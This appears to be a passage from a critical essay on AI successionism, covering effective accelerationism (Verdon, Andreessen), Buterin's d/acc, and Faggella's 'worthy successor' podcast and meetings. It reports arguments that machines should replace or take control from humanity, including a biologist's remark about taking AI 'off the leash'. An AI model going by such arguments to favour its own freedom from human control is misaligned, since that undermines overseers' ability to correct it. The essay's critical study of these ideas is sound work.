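Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, sounded like Sutton and Moravec when he told a conference in May 2023 that humanity might be just "a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He had just left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI. But he presented this outcome as possible, not certain, and it frightened him. That same month he and Bengio were the first to sign a public statement that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority". In October a paper they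 led warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Hinton shares part of Sutton's forecast, but he does not welcome succession and rejects Sutton's advice not to resist it.

LeCun, who then ran AI research at Meta, was as optimistic as Sutton, but his reason contradicts Sutton's. In a public debate with Bengio about extinction, he said, "If it's dangerous, we won't build it." This depends on people being able to decide together not to build something, whereas Sutton bases his forecast on the premise that no one is in a position to make that decision for humanity. If LeCun is right, succession is not inevitable.

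## Effective accelerationism

Sutton argued that nobody can stop AI and that people should welcome what follows. Effective accelerationism is an online movement that began in 2022. Its members drew a similar conclusion from physics and made it a political cause. They shorten the name to e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack") and want AI development to go as fast as possible. Some accept that machines may replace humanity, while others expect people to stay in charge and become much richer.

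### From an anonymous account to a movement

The founder, Guillaume Verdon, is a Canadian physicist. He was working on secret projects at X, Google's laboratory for experimental technology, when he began posting on Twitter as "Beff Jezos". He chose the name so that anyone trying to identify him would think of Amazon rather than Google. In July 2026 he said on Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, that he had felt watched at work and wanted people to judge his ideas without knowing his status.

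During the pandemic, Verdon met like-minded users in Twitter's live audio rooms. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of one such session, he recalls that they bonded over mocking AI safety and effective altruism. Effective altruists try to find out how to do the most good, and many of them work on the risks of AI. Verdon's group adapted their name. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he announced the movement in a May 2022 tweet, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere", and several of his peers asked in reply what it was.

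*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published two months later, was the fullest early statement. Both wrote anonymously. Verdon wrote his part in his last two weeks of free time before founding Extropic, which designs energy-efficient chips for AI. *Forbes* revealed that he was Beff Jezos in December 2023, and he discussed this soon afterwards on the Lex Fridman Podcast. By then the movement had powerful supporters. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Extropic. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon, "you cannot outaccelerate me."

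Verdon's tweets are poor evidence of what he believes, and the *Notes* and his long interviews are a better guide. He told Manifold that he deliberately took the position furthest from the prevailing worry about AI because social media pushes opinion to two extremes, and he called Beff Jezos an "instrumental character".

### What the "Notes" claim

The *Notes* start with the origin of life. Verdon and bayeslord claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy available to do work) and turn it into entropy, or disorder. They say that life does this better than lifeless matter, and that intelligence helps living things find more energy. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and capitalism as a form of intelligence because it moves resources to whichever of these is most useful. In their view, regulators cannot understand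 such a complex system well enough to steer it, and their attempts suppress the variety it needs to adapt. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process towards its limit, the "technocapital singularity".

In the sentence that critics quote most, Verdon and bayeslord write that effective accelerationism "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life", unlike transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings. They add that some members, including Beff himself, are "post-humanists" who think that consciousness must move to non-biological materials to reach the stars.

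Taken alone, the sentence is compatible with Singer's case against speciesism, which protects people as well as machines. But the *Notes* also compare a human-centred view of intelligence with the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth, and they point out that humans would not exist if every earlier species had been afraid of branching into something new. This explains why humans might be glad that *Homo erectus* gave way, but not why *Homo erectus* should have been glad.

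The *Notes* also discuss the fear that humanity's successors might be "zombies", highly intelligent but without experience. Verdon and bayeslord see no need to worry, because they think zombies would be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious minds. The case for experiential succession depends entirely on this claim, but they offer no argument for it and only posit that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale.

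### Who accepts replacement

Other e/acc texts are blunter. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes a website promoting the movement: "We have no affinity for biological humans or even the human mind structure." *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023), an essay in the magazine Palladium, concludes that, for anyone who takes human-level AI seriously, "the aim is to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". That is a fair reading of the website, but it does not fit everyone who has used the label. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, written by a supporter, describes e/acc as covering everything that people used to discuss on the mailing lists of the extropians, a transhumanist group of the 1990s. Most of the topics it lists, which include biotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement, are ways for people themselves to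 advance. Other supporters simply want cheap energy, new medicines and less regulation, and a machine successor is irrelevant to those goals.

Verdon has clarified his position several times, most recently on Manifold, where Hsu asked what he would say to people who don't want humans to disappear, however good their machine successors are. Verdon answered that genes and ideas naturally compete to persist, so he understood the wish, but that people should also look at the contest from outside. He said people can stay as they are and gradually die out, change their genes quickly with the help of AI, or merge with machines. He added that there will also be "pure synthetics" with no connection to humans. He expects all of this to happen, and said, "I'm just at peace with all these paths happening".

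This is milder than the website. He said that accelerating "doesn't mean we have to leave our brains behind", called biology underexplored, and hoped for a partnership in which neither humans nor machines live off the other. He also warned that people who threaten to bomb data centres could provoke the war with machines that they fear. But he remains a successionist by the usual definition, since he accepts a future in which unenhanced humans die out. His slogan is "accelerate or die", and he makes a practical version of the non-resistance claim, that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress". The founders of the AI start-up Mechanize share this view.

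Verdon applies the slogan to genes, companies, ideas and people as if they all had the same stake in persisting. When a gene dies out, nobody has to suffer, and when a company fails to keep up with its rivals, its employees can find other jobs. But a person who embraces AI may pass on her ideas and still lose her life or her livelihood to it.

### The argument from physics

Moravec appealed to evolution and Land to markets. Verdon argues that thermodynamics is more basic and that both evolution and markets follow from it. The *Notes* cite real physics, including the Crooks relation and Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation.

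Gavin Crooks published his relation in the late 1990s. It concerns a small system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature, such as a single folded molecule in water. Suppose an experimenter pulls the molecule open in a fixed way. The work this takes varies a little from one pull to the next, because water molecules jostle it at random. She can also run the procedure backwards and let the molecule fold up again, which gives some work back. The relation is

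P_F(W)/P_R(−W) = exp[(W − ΔF)/kT]

Here P_F(W) is the probability that the forward pull takes an amount of work W, and P_R(−W) is the probability that the reverse procedure returns the same amount. ΔF is the change in the molecule's free energy, the part of the work that one could in principle recover. The rest, W − ΔF, is dissipated as heat. The quantity kT, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature, measures the strength of the random jostling.

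The more energy a change dissipates, the harder it is to reverse. If no energy is dissipated, the exponent is zero and the two probabilities are equal. If the pull dissipates ten times kT, the forward probability is about 22,000 times the reverse one. A burning match gives off more than a billion billion times that much energy, which is why nobody ever sees a match unburn.

England, a physicist then at MIT, extended this reasoning in the 2010s to matter that an outside energy source drives, such as molecules in sunlight on a planet's surface. The molecules constantly rearrange at random. Sometimes they absorb a burst of energy, use it to get over a barrier into a new arrangement, and lose it as heat. They then lack the energy to get back, so they tend to stay. Over time the matter may collect in arrangements that it reached by absorbing and dissipating a lot of energy, and these can look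 designed to fit the energy source. England called this dissipative adaptation. It is a serious idea about how lifelike order might begin, though it describes a tendency in some systems rather than a universal law.

Verdon and bayeslord infer from the Crooks relation that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. But the exponential in the relation compares a change with its own reversal, not one future with another. The probability of the forward change is the exponential multiplied by the probability of the reverse change, which may be so small that the product is small too. For example, a library would dissipate far more energy by burning down than by standing. That dissipation would make the fire hard to undo, but it doesn't make a fire likely, and most libraries stand for decades because paper needs a spark to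 ignite.

The physics also gives intelligence no special role. A log fire burning a kilogram of dry wood an hour gives off more than 4,000 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20. Both processes are irreversible because they produce entropy, and the fire produces it about 200 times as fast. If there were a physical tendency towards whatever produces entropy fastest, it would favour the fire over the brain.

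Verdon could reply that a fire goes out when the wood is gone, while a brain can look for more fuel and, working with others, build power stations. In the Manifold interview he talks less about entropy than about persistence, asking how much energy a system uses to maintain itself and how long it lasts. This is a better criterion, but it comes from natural selection, not the Crooks relation. Bacteria also meet it better than animals with brains do, having lasted more than three billion years. Whether intelligence helps a species last is a question about history and ecology, and the human record is still too short to settle it.

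His remarks about the brain show that he does not value energy use for its own sake. He praised the brain to Hsu for doing so much on 20 watts. He described his goal as the amount of energy that civilisation uses multiplied by the intelligence it gets from each watt, and called the product "the ultimate good". Only the second factor distinguishes a civilisation from a fire that uses the same amount of energy, and that factor does not come from thermodynamics.

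Even if physics did favour intelligence, it would not follow that intelligence is good or that anyone should help advance it. A commenter on the *Notes* imagined a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that it is the will of the universe for her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be right about the nitrogen cycle, but that gives the patient no reason to go untreated.

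Verdon answers that physics offers the only objective measure of progress, whereas pleasure and pain are human biases. He thinks pain is just a noisy signal that one is in danger of not persisting, so it would be better to maximise persistence directly. He compares critics who find this inhuman with people who shouted at Galileo. He is probably right about why animals evolved pain, but a toothache that threatens nobody's survival still hurts, and the sufferer minds the hurt. People could check Galileo's claim about where the planets are with a telescope, but no instrument shows that using more energy is better than using less.

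Verdon prefers to measure civilisations by the Kardashev scale, which ranks them by the energy they command. Hsu illustrated it with alien visitors impressed that Earth's inhabitants now capture half the Sun's output, and Verdon agreed that the movement wanted this. A machine that had killed everyone and was using the same amount of energy to turn the solar system into paperclips would rank just as high. Verdon also seems to need the values he sets aside. He told Hsu that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, but urged people not to cause "unnecessary suffering on the way there".

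### Variety and the risk of ruin

A separate argument in the *Notes* rests on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when fitness varies more among its members. Verdon and bayeslord infer that society should let people experiment freely and let markets determine which experiments succeed. Verdon compares AI safety researchers to an investor who keeps his money out of the market, so that it is safe but never grows.

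This seems like good advice for start-ups. Hsu gave Verdon the obvious reply that worried people would welcome as much variety as possible, as long as somebody kept the risk of disaster to humanity very low. Verdon said "you can't make that trade", because ruling out the extremes would also rule out the breakthroughs. Yet societies routinely make that trade. Biologists, for example, can test thousands of drug candidates under rules that forbid them to release smallpox.

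Selection also works only if there are survivors to learn from. Humanity has only one planet, so it can't absorb failure the way an investor with a hundred start-ups can absorb losing ninety. Verdon recognizes this problem with governments. He complained to Manifold that they improve slowly because nobody can let whole countries fail as companies do, since "that would be devastating for people in that country". This concern is even stronger for an experiment that includes everyone on Earth.

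### Andreessen's manifesto

Most people outside the technology industry first met these ideas through Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), who had talked with bayeslord and Verdon in the recorded session of March 2023. In October, Andreessen (2023) declared in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, "We believe in accelerationism". He ended with a list of more than fifty "patron saints", headed by the accounts of Beff Jezos and bayeslord. The list omits Moravec but includes Nick Land, Adam Smith, Friedrich Hayek, Friedrich Nietzsche, the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who wrote the *Manifesto of Futurism* and helped to write the *Fascist Manifesto*. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* points out that Andreessen also paraphrases Marinetti in the text without naming him there.

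Andreessen's manifesto is accelerationist but not successionist. He is as hostile to caution as Verdon. He lists "existential risk" and "trust and safety" among the slogans of a campaign against technology, and he says that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is "a form of murder". But he does not want machines to replace people. He writes that people will always be "masters of technology, not mastered by technology", and that "all the machines work for us". He wants the human population to grow to 50 billion or more and to settle other planets. Near the end he quotes the physicist David Deutsch as saying that the future is "open, not predetermined", which contradicts the inevitability claim.

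It is much less clear that Andreessen's programme would produce the future he describes. He expects people to keep their place because of comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. He says that this guarantees high employment whatever machines can do. The principle does show that trade can benefit both sides, but it does not determine how much the weaker side earns. If a machine can do a person's job for less than the price of her food, she would have to accept a wage too low to live on to stay employed.

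Moravec expected machines to take all the jobs and planned to support people from taxes. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it would make people "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". If he is wrong about wages, he has rejected the income that could replace them. He also does not explain why machines that outthink their owners would keep working for them. Readers who want humans to stay in charge could follow his advice and bring about control succession by accident.

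### What the movement took from Land

Both men's writing draws on Land, though more for vocabulary than for doctrine. A footnote to the *Notes* credits him with emphasising that capitalism is a form of intelligence. The "technocapital singularity" that the *Notes* set as their goal appears in the first sentence of Land's essay "Meltdown". In 2026 Verdon called himself "Landian" in the sense of believing that capitalism is "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He also constantly uses the Warwick group's word "hyperstition", arguing that people who dwell on AI disasters help to bring them about. Andreessen attributes the phrase "techno-capital machine" to Land and bases a chapter of the manifesto on it.

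Verdon insists that he derived his philosophy from physics. This may well be true of the thermodynamics. Land had drawn on ideas about energy and entropy in *The Thirst for Annihilation* (1992), but that was before Crooks and England published the work that the *Notes* cite. The wording of the footnote also suggests that it was meant to note a similarity more than to acknowledge an influence. But Verdon could hardly have come up with the terms "technocapital singularity" and "hyperstition" independently.

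Andreessen and Verdon both dropped Land's conclusion about people. "Meltdown" describes the market as an invader that uses humanity up, whereas Andreessen says it may be "the most pro-human thing there is". His only reason for reversing Land's verdict is that markets have made people richer so far, which Land never denied. Verdon is closer to Land, since he expects unenhanced humans to lose, but he tells his listeners that they can be part of the future if they embrace it, while Land promised nobody a share in the outcome.

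### Buterin's alternative

The best-known reply to Andreessen from inside the technology industry was "My techno-optimism", a 10,000-word essay (Fortune, 2023) that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published in November 2023. Looking back on the essay in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described himself as enthusiastic about technology in general but worried that people might build superintelligent AI in ways that lead to doom or to "irreversible human disempowerment". So he counts control succession as a disaster even if humans survive it.

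He called his alternative d/acc, where the "d" stands for several words, including "defensive", "decentralized", "democratic" and "differential". Its supporters would accelerate technology while favouring the kinds that help people protect themselves over the kinds that help them do harm. A society that followed it would hurry to develop vaccines and secure software before anyone could easily engineer a virus or automate a cyberattack. Unchained quotes his complaint that both sides of the AI debate have too many plans that involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

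D/acc exposes a gap in the e/acc argument. Even if nobody can stop technology altogether, people may be able to influence the order in which inventions arrive, and that order can determine whether they survive. Thermodynamics does not prevent a government from funding vaccines first, for example. But many tools can be used for both defence and attack. An AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix them or exploit them. Defenders also usually improve by learning from attacks, which would not help if people could not recover from the first serious failure of a superintelligence.

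Buterin has conceded that defence may not be enough. According to Bitcoinist, he proposed liability rules for AI in 2025 and, if those proved too weak, a worldwide "soft pause". The most powerful AI computers would contain chips that need weekly signatures from several international bodies. In an emergency, these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two to give people time to respond.

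Buterin and Verdon debated their differences on the a16z crypto show, in the episode *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, which a16z reposted in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* According to the episode notes, they discussed open-source software, AI that people run on their own hardware, and whether anyone should slow AI down. Both regard concentrated power as the greatest danger. Verdon told Manifold that the worst outcome would be one company or country having far better AI than everyone else, and he wants a constitutional right to own computing power, modelled on the American right to bear arms.

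Verdon and Buterin disagree about a pause. Verdon argues that enforcing one would require something like a world government, that such a body would attract the people least fit to run it, and that China and the United States would cheat on any agreement. He says the defence against harmful AI is better AI in more hands. His point about abuse of power is good, and Buterin's requirement of several signatures only partly addresses it, since the bodies that sign could come under the same influence. But states have checked one another's compliance with arms treaties without a world government, and the possibility of cheating is more a reason to design inspections carefully than to do nothing.

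Spreading AI widely would also protect people mainly from one another. If machines come to do everything better and more cheaply than humans, many competing systems with different owners could displace people as thoroughly as a single system could. Competition might even make it harder for any owner to hold back. Verdon has not explained how decentralisation, a remedy for tyranny, would prevent the control succession that worries Buterin.

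### The movement in 2026

At the start of 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted its podcast about the manifesto (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023). In May, Vox counted the movement's leaders among successionists, whom it described as gaining political power through wealthy supporters close to the Trump administration. The same month, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discussed "sanctuary technology", Buterin's name for systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

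Verdon's views have become somewhat less absolute. He told Manifold that he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks "a balance is important", with a few broad rules at the top. He could imagine some regulation of AI but thinks none is best "for now". Four years after the *Notes* presented his physics as settled, he is also preparing papers with associates of the neuroscientist Karl Friston to make it more formal.

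He also believes that his side has won the policy argument, "at least for now". He says that AI safety had a near-monopoly on opinion in the Bay Area until e/acc provided a counterweight, and that the outcome would otherwise have been pretty bad. He concluded that "the world is way more steerable than you think". He may be exaggerating his influence, but if he is even partly right, a few people with anonymous accounts changed the course of AI, although he also says that nobody can stop it.

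## Daniel Faggella and the "worthy successor"

Verdon says he is at peace with every path the future might take, but Daniel Faggella is not. He wants machines to take over from humanity eventually, but only machines good enough to deserve it. He calls such a machine a "worthy successor", the phrase Moravec used in 1991, and has spent several years asking scientists and philosophers what it should mean. He doubts that the present race between AI companies will produce one.

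Faggella founded Emerj Artificial Intelligence Research, a firm that studies how businesses use AI. In *After AGI with Dan Faggella*, Koetsier reports meeting him at a conference in Panama on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI at or above the human level) and says Faggella has interviewed nearly 1,000 AI leaders. Opponents of successionism talk to him too. The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's non-profit, called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems and interviewed Faggella in 2024 for a podcast episode, *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*. In the episode, which lasts about an hour and a half, he spent some fifteen minutes on what a worthy successor is and about as long on whether humanity should eventually create AGI at all.

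### The standard

In his essay *A Worthy Successor: The Purpose of AGI*, Faggella defines a worthy successor as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) determine the future path of life itself". He describes it as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". He considers creating one the great moral purpose of building AGI.

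The definition is about who decides, so it describes control succession. It also describes a reader's attitude but doesn't specify which properties of the machine would justify it. The word "subsequently" suggests that Faggella's answer is that moral value grows out of capability. This bracketed assumption is a large one, since people don't usually think a stronger or cleverer person matters more than a weaker one.

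In his talks, Faggella says a successor must have two traits, consciousness and "autopoiesis". The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the second term in the 1970s for the way a living cell continually produces its own parts. Faggella stretches it to mean that a mind keeps developing new abilities and new kinds of experience. A bacterium is autopoietic in the biologists' sense but falls far short of his standard.

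Faggella requires both traits because each rules out a future that the other would allow. A conscious machine might enjoy the same perfect afternoon forever and never produce anything new. If a machine kept expanding without feeling anything, it would leave a universe full of activity that was good for nobody. Faggella treats an unconscious successor as a real possibility and a disaster, which makes him more careful than the founders of effective accelerationism, who assumed that unconscious minds would lose out in competition.

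Faggella argues that "potentia" should keep expanding. He takes the term from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza, who held that each thing strives to persist in its being and used the word for its power to do so. Faggella uses it for all the powers by which living things keep themselves going, from a shell or a sense of smell to language and mathematics. Life began with very few of these powers and now has a great many. He argues that it would be arbitrary to stop at the set humans happen to have, when most of what is valuable may still be undiscovered.

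Spinoza's ethics is an awkward basis for Faggella's argument. Spinoza thought that "good" and "bad" are not properties of things in themselves, and that people call a thing good because it helps them to persist. By that standard, humans have no reason to welcome a stronger creature that ends human life. Spinoza also thought people may use animals as they please, because animals differ from them in nature. By the same reasoning, a successor that differed in nature from people could use them as it pleased.

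Faggella's best-known image compares consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it at present. He told an audience in New York that the flame is perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that if another torch could carry it much further, people should let it. According to Vox, he called it silly to try to preserve the species as it is, and warned against questions that would "tie all of our moral aspirations eternally to 23 chromosomes" (humans have 23 pairs). He mocks the future he rejects, in which people rule forever and machines forever serve them, as an "eternal hominid kingdom".

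Faggella is surely right that *Homo sapiens* will not last forever in its present form. But his image of the torch gives people a reason to create conscious machines, if they can, but not to give up their own place, because one torch can light another without going out. Similarly, evolution produced mathematicians without snails dying out. To argue that new minds should replace humans, Faggella needs the further claim that human control would hold the better minds back.

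### What he wants before any handover

Critics often leave out how much Faggella would require before humans step aside. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to produce a superior species "and then step aside". The summary describes his end goal accurately but omits his opinion that nobody should step aside for the machines that companies are now rushing to build.

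He told *Wired* in 2025 that his group did not advocate the destruction of humanity and that it stood for "the slowing down of AI progress, if anything", to make sure that development was going in the right direction. He objects to the race because competition rewards whoever builds a powerful system first. He argues that neither consciousness nor a capacity to discover new value helps a company win, so a laboratory that stopped to investigate either would fall behind.

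As a remedy, Faggella has proposed shared international goals for advanced AI, modelled on the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, so that countries would monitor one another's work and discuss where it should lead. His podcast has run separate series on governing AGI and on relations between the United States and China. Guests on the governance series included Connor Leahy, who wants to stop the AGI race, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks enhancing human intelligence would be a safer path.

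This sets Faggella apart from Sutton, who advises against resisting succession, and Verdon, who wants to go faster. Faggella accepts the three successionist claims only with qualifications. He considers succession desirable only under a strict condition, and inevitable only in the very long run, in which humanity must change or die out somehow. He applies the non-resistance claim only to machines that have met his standard, and recommends resisting, or at least delaying, any others.

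It is hard to judge how firm that recommendation is, because it rests on the weak phrase "if anything." TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he thinks there should be the right amount of AI regulation, which almost anyone could accept. He has been much more precise about the destination than about the rules for getting there, which may be one reason his critics remember only the destination.

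### Guests with different conditions

Faggella hosts a podcast called *The Trajectory*, and "Worthy Successor" is its longest-running theme. He had recorded at least fifteen episodes in the series by the time he interviewed the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, although the notes to an earlier episode described it as the sixth and last. He asks guests what traits a successor would need before they would be content to let it take over, and what developers and regulators should do in the meantime. His guests have given very different answers.

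Of Faggella's guests on The Trajectory, the astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, comes closest to agreeing with him. Rees's episode is titled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". According to the episode notes, he sees humanity as a stepping stone between Darwinian life and minds that design their own successors, and would regard the loss of the human species as less tragic than wasting the chance of a far more diverse future. He had made a similar argument in *On the Future* (2018), writing that a future of unfeeling machines would seem bleak, but that if the machines were conscious, people might as well welcome their dominance.

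Consciousness alone is a low bar for a successor, because tyrants are conscious too. Rees may not have meant that feeling is all a successor needs. He also has less to give up than the title suggests, since he expects machine intelligence to flourish mainly in space, where it would need neither air nor the Earth. A person can look forward to successors in the distant future and still work to prevent a disaster in this century, as Rees did when he helped found a centre at Cambridge that studies threats to human existence.

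Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, suggested a different test for a worthy successor. His interview on The Trajectory is titled "Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games". In other interviews, Bach has described life as a game against entropy that every player eventually loses, and morality as what allows agents to share purposes that outlast them. If a worthy successor is the best player of that game, foresight and cooperation matter more than feeling. Foresight alone would not make a successor worthy, since Bostrom's hypothetical paperclip maximiser would also plan for billions of years. If cooperation is essential too, people could be among the players, which makes it less clear that they are being succeeded.

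The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, doesn't seem to have a single successor in mind. His episode of The Trajectory is titled "A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures". In mathematics, a state space is the set of all conditions a system could be in, so the title suggests many good futures rather than one best mind. The episode notes direct listeners to his fiction, which includes "The Gentle Romance", a story about a man whose AI assistant gradually becomes part of him until he gives up his body. The story isn't a policy proposal, but it depicts a merger in which the man takes each step himself.

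Carlsmith moves further from replacement. In his episode of The Trajectory, "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the 'Successor'", the successor is a whole society rather than an entity, as in Faggella's definition. People could go on living in such a civilisation and taking part in its decisions. Nick Bostrom opened the series with an episode about AGI "that saves room for us", and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson spoke of AGI that would develop human values without replacing them. Faggella presumably chose the episode titles, and the guests might sum up their views differently. Even so, their views range widely, from Rees's willingness to make room for conscious machines to Bostrom's concern that people should still have a place.

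Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and is outside the series, has produced a more practical list. He would be more willing to accept AI successors if they were conscious, were clearly many distinct individuals, and cared about things like art, philosophy and curiosity. He noted that a paperclip maximiser would have to study physics to do its job but would have no such reason to make music. He thought AI was on course to be individual in one sense, because many copies of a model run at once, but he was unsure whether the copies would resemble a nation or a hive. People can at least begin to investigate that question, unlike the undiscovered values in Faggella's account.

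This variety supports a fair defence of the campaign. Faggella asks what should govern the future, and a guest can answer that humans should. His definition also sets conditions, and it commits nobody to handing over anything until something meets them. One reader of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay, complained in the comments that its author could not state Faggella's view in a form Faggella would recognise.

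The defence holds better for the interviews than for Faggella's framing of them. One of the podcast's three standing questions is what kind of posthuman future "we" are moving towards or should be moving towards, which leaves no obvious room for the answer "none". According to its description, the podcast will address "what's after man" and how people should define and create a worthy successor. Guests who want to defend a human future must first reject the wording. Several have done so, and Faggella published what they said, but a listener who hears the question repeatedly may well conclude that only the details of the succession are still in dispute.

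### The meetings in San Francisco and New York

In mid-2025 Faggella held a Sunday symposium for about a hundred people in a mansion above the Golden Gate in San Francisco. His invitation said that the event focused on the posthuman transition and "not on AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity". He told Kylie Robison, who attended for *Wired*, that the large laboratories no longer discuss the possibility that AGI will end humanity, because their incentives don't permit it.

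Two of the speakers there were more cautious than the theme suggested. The writer Ginevra Davis warned that translating human values into a machine might be impossible, and suggested building AI that could look for deeper values people have not yet found. Michael Edward Johnson, a philosopher who works on consciousness, called consciousness the home of value. He pointed out that people who build AI without understanding consciousness could end up enslaving something that suffers, or trusting their future to something that feels nothing. His warning counts against any early handover, because it applies until somebody has a working theory of consciousness. Faggella spoke last, on the two traits.

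The New York meeting took place at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Sigal Samuel described it for Vox in May 2026. Faggella let her attend on condition that she name only the keynote speakers she quoted. She reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, along with members of think tanks that directly shape the American government's AI policy. She doesn't say how many came from the companies or the think tanks, or whether their employers knew.

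One keynote speaker, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress who now campaigns for AI regulation, openly disagreed and said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish. Faggella called him brave and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella was joking, but also acknowledging that most of the public would side with Carson. In his own talk, Faggella asked the audience to consider "unpolite, uncouth" possibilities, including that AI might spread consciousness and create kinds of bliss that humans cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly.

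Afterwards Faggella and a couple of dozen others went for drinks on a hotel balcony. A biologist told Samuel that people should have AI work out how best to merge humans with machines and then "take it off the leash", so that it could direct its own evolution and humanity's. He added that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from one of the large AI companies said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with no humans surviving, because developers had trained AI on human writing and so the human spirit would, in a sense, live on.

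Neither man was applying Faggella's standard. Freeing a system from human control before anyone knows what it values skips the question of whether it is worthy. The researcher was content with a machine that had learned from human texts, whether or not it felt anything. A national library also preserves much of the human spirit, but nobody thinks it would make up for the death of its readers. If these remarks are typical, some of Faggella's followers have accepted his conclusion without his conditions. Two people talking over cocktails are too few to establish that, though it is uncomfortable that one of them helps to build the machines.

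Samuel found that some guests were transhumanists, who want some version of humanity to continue, while others looked forward to descendants that were no longer human in any sense. Not all of them accepted the label "AI successionist", which Samuel used for the whole subculture. Émile Torres (2026), a philosopher and critic of the technology industry, argues in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label obscures important differences. Torres says that many people who want posthumans to take over from the biological species reject AI successionism, because they want those posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves. But people outside the biologist's select group would lose their place either way, so the difference between merger and replacement matters little to them.

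### Whether anyone can define potentia

Faggella's critics have had trouble saying what potentia is. Shapiro, who says he used to believe in succession himself, describes it as "the spark of life", but only "as far as I can tell". The vagueness matters because potentia is supposed to be a standard for ranking futures, not only an inspiring name, and perhaps for ranking one so far above another that people should make way for it.

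Any simple ranking by potentia has a problem at the top, where lifeless things can outrank animals. If potentia is the ability to persist, a black hole with the mass of the Sun has more of it than any animal, because it should last for something like 10^67 years. If potentia is the number of different states a thing can be in, a hot gas ranks above an animal, because the atoms of a mouse can be arranged in vastly more ways when they are drifting about than when they form a mouse.

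Faggella means something closer to the range of things a being can do on purpose, which excludes gas. This reading has a different problem, because these powers include the power to deceive, torture and exterminate. A being that had all of these as well as every kinder ability would score higher than one with only the kinder abilities. The score also leaves out how a being uses its powers, which is what its victims care about.

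Faggella can answer that consciousness is required as well, but then he has to say how the two traits combine. If they multiply, a being with a thousand times humanity's power and a hundredth of its capacity for feeling would count as ten times better. If feeling always comes first, the ideal successor may be the machine that enjoys one perfect afternoon forever, which autopoiesis was meant to exclude. The philosopher Robert Nozick described a related problem for utilitarians in 1974. If a "utility monster" got far more pleasure than anyone else from whatever it consumed, their theory would require everybody to be sacrificed to it. Faggella's theory would require the same sacrifice to a being with far more potentia than anyone else, and someone who accepts the theory would have to consider that just.

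Faggella would probably reply that he isn't proposing a formula, and that if most value is still undiscovered, any measure people write down today will be wrong, much as a snail's idea of the good life would leave out music. This is reasonable, but without a measure, nobody can tell whether a machine is discovering new value or merely doing strange things.

Several of his guests seem to avoid this problem, without discussing it, by treating worthiness as a set of minimum conditions rather than something to maximise. For example, a successor must be conscious, keep developing and leave room for people. Gas clouds and black holes fail the first condition, and a monster that eats everyone fails the last. But such conditions only establish what would make a successor tolerable. They don't support the stronger claim that a being with more potentia than humanity has a better right to the future,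 which is what makes Faggella's position successionist.

### Who would judge

The "you" in Faggella's definition could be anybody. If every person must gladly prefer the machine's rule, a single refusal would block it, as Carson's would have in New York. If a majority or a committee of experts is enough, the rest will live under a ruler they did not choose. Their right to refuse is a large subject of its own, but even a willing judge would face two difficulties.

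A judge could be wrong about consciousness. In 2023 a group led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long drew up a list of indicators of consciousness from the leading scientific theories, such as whether a system broadcasts information widely among its parts. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time. But the list depends on those theories, which disagree with one another. Asking the machine doesn't help much either, since a system trained on human writing can draw on many descriptions of feelings whether or not it has any.

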